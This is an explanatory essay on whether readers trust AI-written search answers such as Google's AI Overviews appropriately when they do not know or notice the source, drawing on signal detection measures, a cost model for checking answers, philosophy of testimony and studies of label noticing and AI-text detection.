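# Do people trust answers correctly when they cannot tell that a model wrote them?

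## What does it mean to trust an answer correctly when its source is unclear?

Search engines, help pages and phone apps now answer many questions with text from a language model, a computer program that learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read example. They are short answers, written by Google's Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results. Google says more than two billion people see them. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether readers trust such answers correctly, which roughly means believing the right ones and doubting the wrong ones. This is hard even when people know that a model wrote the answer, and often they do not know or have forgotten.

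In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. For 96.4% of them, Google showed an AI Overview, a model-written answer inside an ordinary page of search results. One question was whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. AI Overviews are rarer outside health. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, and on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

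An instruction may be sound even if no cited page supports it, so spotting the bad citation would not tell the parent whether to follow it. Knowing what kind of author wrote the confident paragraph would help the parent decide.

### How readers lose track of the author

Provenance means where an answer came from, here mainly whether a person or a model wrote it. Readers can lack this information in four ways.

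Readers are sometimes not told that a model wrote an answer. On 20 October 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some boxes on Google's desktop site had lost the "AI Overview" label, while the same boxes on mobile phones still had it. The examples were answers about films and television shows. Schwartz, who has covered Google Search for years, suspected a bug, and a bug had removed Google's labels before.

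In other cases, a notice exists but readers miss it. Google attaches a warning to its health answers, advising people to consult a professional and adding that "AI responses may include mistakes". According to a Guardian investigation, published in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, people saw this warning only if they pressed "Show more" and read to the end, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. Google did not dispute the placement but replied that the answers themselves often recommend seeing a doctor. Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realize a machine wrote the answers, because Google puts the answer boxes into everyone's search page, whereas people who use a chatbot have chosen to open one. They measured the boxes and not the readers, so this is a guess that experiments on awareness can test.

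A reader may also notice the label and later forget what it said. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) applies psychology's source monitoring framework to work with AI. According to this framework, people infer where a fact came from when they recall it, rather than storing the source with the fact. They rely on qualities of the memory, such as what the page looked like, where and when they saw it, how it felt, and how much mental work it took. If two sources leave similar memories, the inference fails. A parent who read the box on Monday may sincerely tell a friend on Friday that a hospital website recommended keeping the child awake.

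Finally, people can see the label, remember it, and still wrongly assume that the box summarizes the results below it. This is a natural assumption, and Google describes its Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". But Agnoli and colleagues found that the boxes cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for the same health questions. In Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the websites that the boxes cited did not appear on the first page of results. A parent who trusts the hospital pages near the top, and trusts the box as a summary of them, is mistaken about where its information comes from, even after seeing the label.

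These failures probably need different remedies. Restoring a label helps people who were never shown one, but by itself it does little for people who forget it within days or who think "AI Overview" means a summary of the hospital pages.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or a decision. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and stand to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for answers means acting on them. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because starting it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, adds the opposite case,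 in which people have little trust in a system but must depend on it anyway. A parent with a sick child might be in that position at three in the morning, when no clinic is open.

Verification means checking an answer against another source before using it, for example by calling a nurse before following medical advice. Whether people verify an answer is a poor measure of how much they trust it, because they check answers they believe when a mistake would be serious and skip checking answers they doubt when a mistake wouldn't matter.

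Lee and See use industrial cases to illustrate two ways of getting reliance wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Raees and Papangelis apply the same distinction to advice, defining overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

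Calibration is the match between how confident people are in answers and how often those answers are right. Someone who is on average 80% sure of a batch of answers is well calibrated on that batch if 80% of them are right. High trust is therefore not an error in itself. If a reference work is right 95% of the time, a reader who doubts half of it trusts it too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, calls calibration relational because it compares trust with actual performance, so a general trust score cannot measure it. For the same reason, a survey finding that most people trust AI answers doesn't show whether they trust them correctly unless someone also checks the answers.

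Trust can match accuracy on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, a reader who is 80% sure of every answer, sound or absurd, has a perfect average, but that confidence doesn't help them pick out the errors. Lee and See use the word resolution for the degree to which trust rises and falls with the quality of the thing trusted, which this reader lacks. For single answers that are either right or wrong, researchers usually measure resolution with methods from signal detection theory.

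### Telling right from wrong, and being easy to convince

Psychologists first applied signal detection theory to perception, in experiments where listeners said whether they had heard a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how it extends to any task where people sort two kinds of thing. Here, readers sort right answers from wrong ones by how plausible they seem. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two ranges overlap, so readers need a cut-off and accept any answer above it. With a lower cut-off, they accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. To accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, they have to get better at telling the two apart.

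Two proportions describe what a reader does. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. From these come two measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Points below the middle have negative values, so z(0.16) is about −1.

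The first measure, d' (pronounced "d prime"), is discernment, or how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell them apart, and higher values mean better discernment. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold, or how readily the person accepts any answer, right or wrong. A negative c means the person tends to accept answers, and a positive c means they tend to reject them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same scheme for advice from AI, counting correct advice that people follow as hits and incorrect advice that they follow as false alarms.

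Now give two readers the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 7 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| d' | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| c | −0.77 | −0.14 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 73 |

B is more critical than A in the sense that B accepted only 7 wrong answers and A accepted 12. But their d' is almost the same, so B is no better than A at telling wrong answers from right ones. B accepts fewer answers of both kinds, and in avoiding 5 of the errors A accepted, B also rejected 12 more right answers. Counting right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, A made 80 correct decisions and B made 73.

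A's record shows how totals can mislead. A accepts 84 of the 100 answers, close to the 80 that are right, but accepts 60% of the errors. A makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as someone who accepted every answer without reading it. When most answers are right, the percentage of correct decisions hardly measures whether a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for people checking AI-assisted work, and the same reasoning applies to accepting answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reader with A's discernment facing these 100 answers should set c at about −1.35, which is much more lenient than A's threshold. That reader would accept about 16 of the 20 errors and still make between 81 and 82 correct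 decisions, the most possible at this level of discernment. A sensible policy therefore sometimes involves overreliance in the plain sense of accepting wrong answers. The paper uses the term only for a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and calls the opposite fault reflexive suspicion.

Which reader does better depends on the stakes and the mix of right and wrong answers. B's record is better than A's once accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. When it is four times as bad, the best threshold is neutral (c = 0). If half of the answers were wrong and both readers kept their habits, A would get 65 decisions in 100 right and B would get 70. Provenance matters here because learning that a model wrote an answer can change the reader's estimate of the odds that it is right.

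Researchers have confused thresholds with discernment before. In 1949 Garland, a president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays. This puzzled the profession until it emerged that some were readier than others to call an image abnormal. More recently, the confusion arose over Bad News, a browser game that teaches the tricks of misinformation and has had more than a million players. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the earlier data in which, with two exceptions, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which every player saw the same headlines before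 the game and the same other headlines after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found no improvement in discernment. They add that blanket suspicion is likely to do harm overall, because most of the news people see is true.

These measures assume that the plausibility of right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, which researchers cannot test with simple accept-or-reject data. d' is also unstable when there are few answers. For example, if B had accepted 8 errors instead of 7, B's d' would have dropped from 1.06 to 0.93. And when someone accepts every right answer or no wrong ones, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half an answer to each count.

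### What studies collect, and what it leaves out

Few studies of AI advice report d' and c. Raees and Papangelis examined only experiments in which researchers tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and most of the 22 used simpler quantities.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants for them, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them. Eight experiments recorded how often participants agreed with the AI. This improves on ratings because it measures behaviour, but it means little unless we know how often the AI was right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises researchers for using this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two ideas differ.

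Agreement is also a flawed measure because a person who already believed the right answer before reading it in an AI's advice hasn't relied on that advice. Most of the 22 experiments therefore had participants answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people abandoned a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite incorrect advice. The design is clever, but it differs from using a search engine, where people type a question because they don't have an answer yet.

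Sixteen of the experiments measured whether the final decision was correct. That measure mixes discernment with threshold, as the scores of A and B do. Overreliance alone, the share of wrong answers that people accept, misleads in the other direction. By that measure, B does much better than A, and a reader who rejects everything does better than both.

Studies of real search pages mostly record clicks. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Fewer clicks mean fewer chances to verify an answer, but click counts don't show whether the answer people stopped at was right. People who do click may also be reading further rather than checking the answer.

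Time spent on an answer does not show that somebody checked it. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno, 2026), 103 people judged ready-made answers to reasoning problems, some of them puzzles with a tempting wrong solution. (If a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Participants spent an average of 13 to 15 seconds on each puzzle, and accepted about half of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones.

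## How much should it matter that a model wrote the answer?

Readers who cannot spot an error by reading an answer can still decide which answers to check. Checking takes effort, so the decision depends on how likely an answer is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Knowing who wrote an answer helps readers judge how likely it is to be wrong, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much it helps.

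### When is an answer worth checking?

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and a check costs C and always finds the error. Readers who act without checking lose pL on average. Readers who check pay C and never lose L. Checking is therefore the better choice when

pL > C

which is the same as saying that L must be greater than C/p.

For an answer of unknown origin, p is an average. Let e(model) be the share of model-written answers that are wrong, e(page) the share of wrong answers on pages that people wrote, and q the chance that a model wrote this one. Then

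p = q·e(model) + (1 − q)·e(page)

In an invented example, models are wrong 10% of the time and pages written by people 4% of the time, each is equally likely to be the source (q = 0.5), and a check costs 1. An answer from an unknown source is then wrong with probability p = 0.07. Readers should check once L, the loss from a wrong answer, passes 10 if they know a model wrote the answer, 25 if they know a person wrote it, and about 14.3 if they don't know.

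| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Source known: what to check | Average cost | Source unknown: what to check | Average cost | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | nothing | 0.35 | nothing | 0.35 | 0 |
| 12 | model answers | 0.74 | nothing | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 14.3 | model answers | 0.79 | either choice | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 20 | model answers | 0.90 | everything | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 | everything | 1.00 | everything | 1.00 | 0 |

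When a wrong answer carries a loss of L = 12, readers who don't know the source never check, and lose an average of 0.07 × 12 = 0.84 per answer. Readers who know the source check every model answer, at a loss of 1 each, and accept the others at an average loss of 0.48, so they lose 0.74 per answer overall. Not knowing the source therefore adds 0.10 to the average loss. It adds nothing when L is below 10, where nobody should check, or above 25, where everybody should check every answer. At any L, it adds at most about a fifth of the loss from one check.

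This result makes it less important to know whether a model wrote the answer. A parent whose child has bumped their head should call a nurse whether a person or a model wrote the advice, and someone curious about an actor's age doesn't need to check the answer in either case.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two error rates. If models and pages were wrong equally often, the source would never affect the decision. If models were wrong less often, the source would matter again, but readers should then check the pages people wrote. A larger gap makes the source matter over a wider range. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a simulation of people searching a mixture of human and AI answers, assumes that 6% of medical answers by people and 29% of those by an early ChatGPT are wrong. With these rates and C = 1, the two thresholds are about 17 and 3.4.

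Zerhoudi also gives the simulated readers a limited supply of effort, and each check uses some of it. They checked 34.5% of answers, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure real people, but the idea is sensible. Checking takes more effort as a reader gets tired, so the twentieth answer of the evening has to be riskier than the first to be worth looking up.

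The first of two simplifications that need correcting is the single error rate for models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI tools, assumes that users may know how a system does on general tests but not how reliable it is on their particular question. An "AI" label gives the reader an average error rate, but the risk of error in the answer at hand may be much higher or lower.

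The second assumption is that the check is perfect. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on stored information, works out what happens when checks are fallible and declining to act is also an option. If p is again 0.07 and a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, an answer that passes is still wrong in about 0.8% of cases. If doing nothing means a loss of 5, acting on an answer that passes is not justified once the loss from a mistake would exceed about 600. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the stakes are moderate, but when they are very high and the only available check is unreliable, it's better not to act on the advice.

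### Mistakes that look like careful work

So far every answer from the same kind of author has been equally likely to be wrong. But readers can often tell which human-written answers are more likely to be wrong, because carelessness tends to show. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one human-written answer in ten looks careless and that those answers account for half of the wrong ones. A careless-looking answer is then wrong 20% of the time and a tidy one only 2.2% of the time, so a tidy answer is worth checking only when L is above 45.

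Language models write tidily whether or not they are right, so a tidy model answer is still wrong 10% of the time in this example and is worth checking once L passes 10. Among tidy answers, the source therefore changes the decision when L is between 10 and 45, instead of between 10 and 25. Someone who mistakes a model's answer for a person's will wrongly treat its tidiness as a sign that it is right.

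*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models can produce text that looks just like human judgment through a process that isn't judgment. It lists seven differences between the two, including experience and metacognition, which is roughly the ability to know what one doesn't know. The practical worry is that fluent text makes evaluation "easier to omit". *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that text from a model will preserve the general style of a human practice more consistently than it preserves who said something or what would count against it. If so, a model's medical advice could keep the tone of a good leaflet but omit its exception for infants.

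*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 forum essay, also complains from experience that models admit ignorance much less than people, who will generally say they don't know when asked about 17th-century Spain or crop rotation. The essay's trials were in reproductive biology, with models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Still, "I don't know" is a useful signal, and its absence means less when a model wrote the text.

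### Is the second source independent?

Most people check an answer by finding a second source that agrees with it. That agreement is stronger evidence if the two sources could have gone wrong independently. In an example from the forum essay, David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. But Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David is relying on one source when he thinks he has two.

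Under the checking rule, the source of a page can greatly change when a further check is worthwhile. For a yes-or-no question with the invented error rates from before, a model and a page that err independently are both right 86.4% of the time and both wrong 0.4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.4 ÷ 86.8, or about 0.46%, so a further check is worthwhile only when L exceeds 217. If somebody copied the page from the model's answer, the agreement adds no evidence, so the chance of error stays at 10% and the threshold stays at 10.

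Readers usually can't tell which case they are in. If 16% of the pages they might consult repeat the model's answer, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises nearly fivefold, to about 2.2%, and the threshold falls to 46.

I took the 16% from *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search tools in which a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. For Microsoft's Copilot the figure was 27.8%. Nearly all of these sources came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues of searches where bad information could damage people's health or finances. The audit found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after adjusting for how highly each document ranked. A page that a model wrote doesn't necessarily repeat the error in the answer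 box, so my 16% overstates the copying, but the answer and its sources are less independent than they look.

The likelihood that a model wrote a web page depends partly on the type of site. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages in 2026, on 4.6% of .org pages, and on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The same method flagged 0.57% of .edu pages and 0.41% of .gov pages in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so part of that 1% is probably false alarms. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew found the signs on more than a third. A parent who checks a medical answer on a government website is therefore much more likely to get a second opinion written by a person than one who checks it on a recent commercial page.

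Google's system composes the answer box from pages it has retrieved, so finding the same answer on the cited page shows that the box reported the page accurately, but not that the page is right.

Asking a second model doesn't help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent ones, while averaging the forecasts of three people with a correlation of 0.2 is like averaging about 2.1. These models are old, but newer ones may have the same problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Shared origins are not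 unique to AI, because newspapers and websites also copy from each other.

### Who answers for the answer?

A person who gives bad advice can be questioned, corrected or blamed. Philosophers discuss what this is worth in their work on testimony, which means learning something because someone told you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the central dispute. Reductionists, in a tradition that goes back to David Hume, hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, called a defeater.

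If you ask a stranger in a foreign city for directions, it seems reasonable to believe the reply although you know almost nothing about the stranger, which favours the non-reductionists. Reductionists can point to a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, which it seems gullible to believe merely because you have no reason to doubt it. Non-reductionists reply that people are poor at noticing when a particular statement is false, so requiring positive reasons for belief would rule out much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge.

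An unlabelled answer box resembles both cases, because its author is as unknown as the blogger but it appears on a page the reader may have used for years. Reductionists would ask whether that experience is a good enough reason to believe the answer. For non-reductionists, a label saying that a model wrote the answer matters because it may be a defeater, and readers who never saw one may be blameless in believing the answer.

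Both positions assume that there is a speaker. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that a machine can be a speaker. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking responsibility for it. They argue that a machine cannot assert or testify because nobody can hold it responsible. Brandom's example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell's signal, but the parrot has made no claim. On this view, a model's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for the machine.

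If the parrot in the example is right 96% of the time, a listener who has kept count can apply the checking rule to its squawks. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can form beliefs based on a machine's observed reliability, but they insist that the responsibility then lies with those people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who is responsible for mistakes.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that anything capable of assertion must be open to sanction by those it deals with, and that language models are not. But they add that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. One could therefore read an AI Overview as Google's own assertion. Google's warning that the answers may include mistakes weakens that reading, because Google is not vouching for them.

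Other philosophers want to widen the concept of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that meets three conditions: it states something, no other person is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it seems to the hearer like a human's. A model-written answer that passes for a person's fits this description well. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people already treat AI systems' factual claims as testimony, and refuse only when the output concerns the system's own inner states.

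Freiman also discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's example of automated train announcements that sound like a live person. Fricker calls them "fake testimony", yet thinks that a traveller who learns they are automated still has good grounds for believing them. This is the best case for thinking that provenance doesn't matter, but it works because a recording replays sentences that someone at the railway chose. A language model composes new sentences, and usually nobody reads them before the public does.

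The checking rule already includes some of the value of accountability, because people who would suffer for a mistake have a reason to avoid it, which lowers their error rate. The rest of the value comes after a mistake is made. If the author can be made to apologise, pay or correct the page, the reader loses less and the next reader may lose nothing.

### The case for judging the content

Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that editors shouldn't judge a manuscript by who or what wrote it. Reviewers at *Bioethics* assess whether an argument is sound, and double-anonymous review deliberately hides who made it. Editors also can't verify whether a model wrote a manuscript, because detection tools are unreliable and light editing defeats them. Schuklenk argues that a journal needs a guarantor,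 a named person who vouches for the accuracy of the claims and faces professional consequences if they are wrong.

This addresses the worry about accountability without requiring anyone to know who wrote the text. But it works poorly for search. Reviewers are experts, whereas the parent is searching because they can't judge medical advice on its merits. Google also knows which answers its model wrote, so it can label them without a detection tool. And nobody is named as responsible for what appears in the answer box.

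The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that readers have reason to consider who wrote a text, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But because readers have limited time and expertise, he treats an expert's choice of words as "evidence about evidence", a reason to think the text deserves attention. In the comments, Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that, once a paper is published there, it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter objected that papers vary greatly even in top journals, so the author's identity is still some evidence of quality.

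A search engine's reputation could justify trust as a journal's does. Someone who has found Google's results useful for years has a positive reason to trust what appears there that doesn't depend on anybody's word. An audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues gives this some support, since it found that the websites the boxes cited were more credible than those in the ordinary first-page results. But it also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the box reported them accurately, and nobody at Google reads each box as reviewers read each journal paper.

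Much of that reputation also dates from a time when Google chose pages and people wrote them. Readers who don't realise that a model wrote the box will apply the old record to it, which is worse than knowing that they can't tell who wrote it. In the invented example, readers who are sure that a person wrote every answer check nothing until L reaches 25, so at L = 20 they lose 1.40 per answer on average. Readers who know that they can't tell the source check everything and lose 1.00, and readers who know the source lose 0.90.

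## Do people notice that an answer came from a model?

Readers can take an answer's source into account only if they notice it. Most Americans at least know that search engines show AI answers. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they don't and 10% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

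Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an earlier survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Asked how often they come across these summaries, 65% said at least sometimes, 17% said rarely or never, and 13% weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 62% said they see them often, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Older people may do fewer searches that bring up a summary, or they may see as many but recognise fewer.

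The survey cannot separate these explanations, because someone who has read dozens of AI answers without realising it will give the same reply as someone who has never seen one. Pew would have got 65% if every adult in the sample had come across AI summaries and about a third failed to notice or remember them, or if only 65% had come across them and all of those people noticed and remembered.

Some people also report seeing labels that weren't there. In a persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that had no AI label, and 150 of them (29.5%) later said they had seen one. Nearly all of this group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so they probably inferred that there had been a label. People who answer "yes" in a survey may likewise be relying on general knowledge about search engines.

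A survey by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that invests in AI, has little bearing on whether people notice that a model wrote an answer. Gallup (2025) reported that only 36% of 3,975 US adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six common kinds. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans don't realise they use such products, and news reports put the figure at 64%. But the products included weather apps, maps and streaming services, as Jones (2025) explained in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, and most respondents did recognise that assistants such as Siri use AI. The survey shows that people use the word "AI" more narrowly than Gallup does, which is different from mistaking a machine's writing for a person's.

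### A sentence below the text

Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers know what each person saw. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, recruited 828 adults who matched the German population in age, gender and education, and analysed the 774 who said at the end that their answers were fit to use. Each person read one short text on diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, and a nutrition scientist checked that they were correct. For 383 people, a sentence directly below the text read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The other 391 saw no source.

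After participants had rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend about it, the researchers asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of the 383 people who had seen the sentence, 159 (41.5%) said yes, and 135 of those named ChatGPT or an AI. The others typed nonsense, left the box empty or couldn't remember, and one named a university. König and colleagues give 41.5% as the share who noticed the source, but only 35% could say what it was. Guessing probably added little to the 35%, because in the group without the sentence, 6.9% thought the text had named its author but none of them named an AI.

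This is a poor result for such a plain notice, given that the text was under 200 words long and participants had passed two attention checks. The experiment may understate how often people notice such a sentence. Participants expected questions about the text, which may have drawn their attention to its content, and some may have read the sentence and forgotten it by the time they reached the question. A notice placed elsewhere can do much better. In the chatbot experiment, 97.8% of those who saw an AI label before the conversation remembered it, or about 97% after allowing for the 29.5% who would have said so anyway. But they were chatting with a machine, where a label tells people what they already assume.

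The sentence made no clear difference to what people thought of the text. On a seven-point scale, average trustworthiness was 5.21 with the sentence and 5.38 without it, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations that chance could explain (p = 0.061). The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of 0.28 standard deviations, which would still be small. Interest, understanding, and willingness to act on the advice or share it were also similar in the two groups. But almost two-thirds of the labelled group couldn't say that a model had written the text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how readers respond when they know.

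König and colleagues therefore also compared people who had noticed the sentence with people who had missed it. The only clear difference was that those who noticed were less willing to share the text (an average of 3.34, against 3.83 for those who missed it). People were not randomly assigned to notice the sentence, so the gap could come from other differences between people who read notes below a text and people who don't. Every text was accurate, so the experiment could not test whether noticing the source helps people reject wrong answers.

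Few people passed the source on. Of the 569 participants who wrote a usable message to a friend, 17 (3%) mentioned AI, so a friend reading any of the other messages would not be told that AI was involved. König and colleagues describe this as 3% of those who noticed the label, but the 569 include people who were not shown one. Even if all 17 were in the labelled half, they would make up only about 6% of that half.

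Education and nutrition knowledge predicted who could name the source. Each extra year of education multiplied the odds by 1.14, and each extra correct answer on a nutrition quiz multiplied them by 1.15. All else being equal, four more years of education would raise a 35% chance of naming the source to about 48%. Age, income and enthusiasm for technology made no clear difference. The people who knew least about nutrition were the most likely to miss the warning that a model wrote the advice, and they are also the least able to spot a mistake in it.

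### Does the writing give the model away?

Readers who miss the label, or who search when Google's label has disappeared, might still recognise AI writing by its style, but for years the evidence suggested that they couldn't. In six experiments with about 4,600 people, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked readers to tell AI-written self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, from ones written by people. Readers were right 50% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) lists similar early results, including one in which training raised accuracy to only about 55% on texts by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

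Newer results are mostly similar, though with more exceptions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people could not reliably do better than chance, and in six, that they could. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly above 50%. One of the studies used texts much like those in an answer box. In it, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists read replies to mental-health questions that people had sent to newspapers, and could not tell the AI's advice from the experts'.

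The larger individual studies give accuracy rates between about 44% and 59%:

- Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them by models. Accuracy was about 59%, and people leaned slightly towards answering "human". Factual and tightly structured texts were easier to identify than more complex genres, which is mildly encouraging for help pages.
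- Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had another 214 people judge posts that a person had drafted and a model had reworked. Accuracy was 49%, and readers who were unsure assumed that a person had written the post.
- Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, showed 390 Japanese adults seven model-written comments on public policy and one by a person. They recognised 43.7% of the model texts and 45.4% of the human one.

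The Japanese figures are no worse than chance. Participants chose from a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the midpoint as wrong, so random picks would have been right 43% of the time. The results also varied a lot by model. Participants recognised Claude 3.5's text 56% of the time but the one by OpenAI's o1 only 25% of the time. The study used only one comment from each model, so differences in topic and length may explain part of that gap.

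A small group of people are very good at this, which these averages don't show. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of which were written by models. Four of the nine either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing. They flagged 57% of the models' articles as model-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their d', a signal detection measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about 0.1, where 0 means they couldn't tell them apart at all. The other five used models for writing and editing nearly every day. They flagged 93% of the models' articles and about 4% of the human ones, a d' of about 3.2. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

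The non-users were poorly calibrated. Their verdicts were right only about half the time, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

Five people are a small basis for a general claim about frequent users. Russell and colleagues found the first by chance and then looked for four others with a similar background. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, and none once the model was told to sound human. But other studies also find skilled readers. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified the source of 83.1% of answers to real questions about eye disease. They recognised 96% of the specialists' answers as human but mistook 30% of the chatbots' answers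 for a specialist's.

Frequent use alone doesn't seem to teach people to recognize model-written text. Zaitsu and colleagues found no clear advantage for people who used language models more often. Their participants were members of the public who reported how often they wrote with a model, while the five in the American study edited and produced text with models for work. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may read its prose no more carefully than anyone else.

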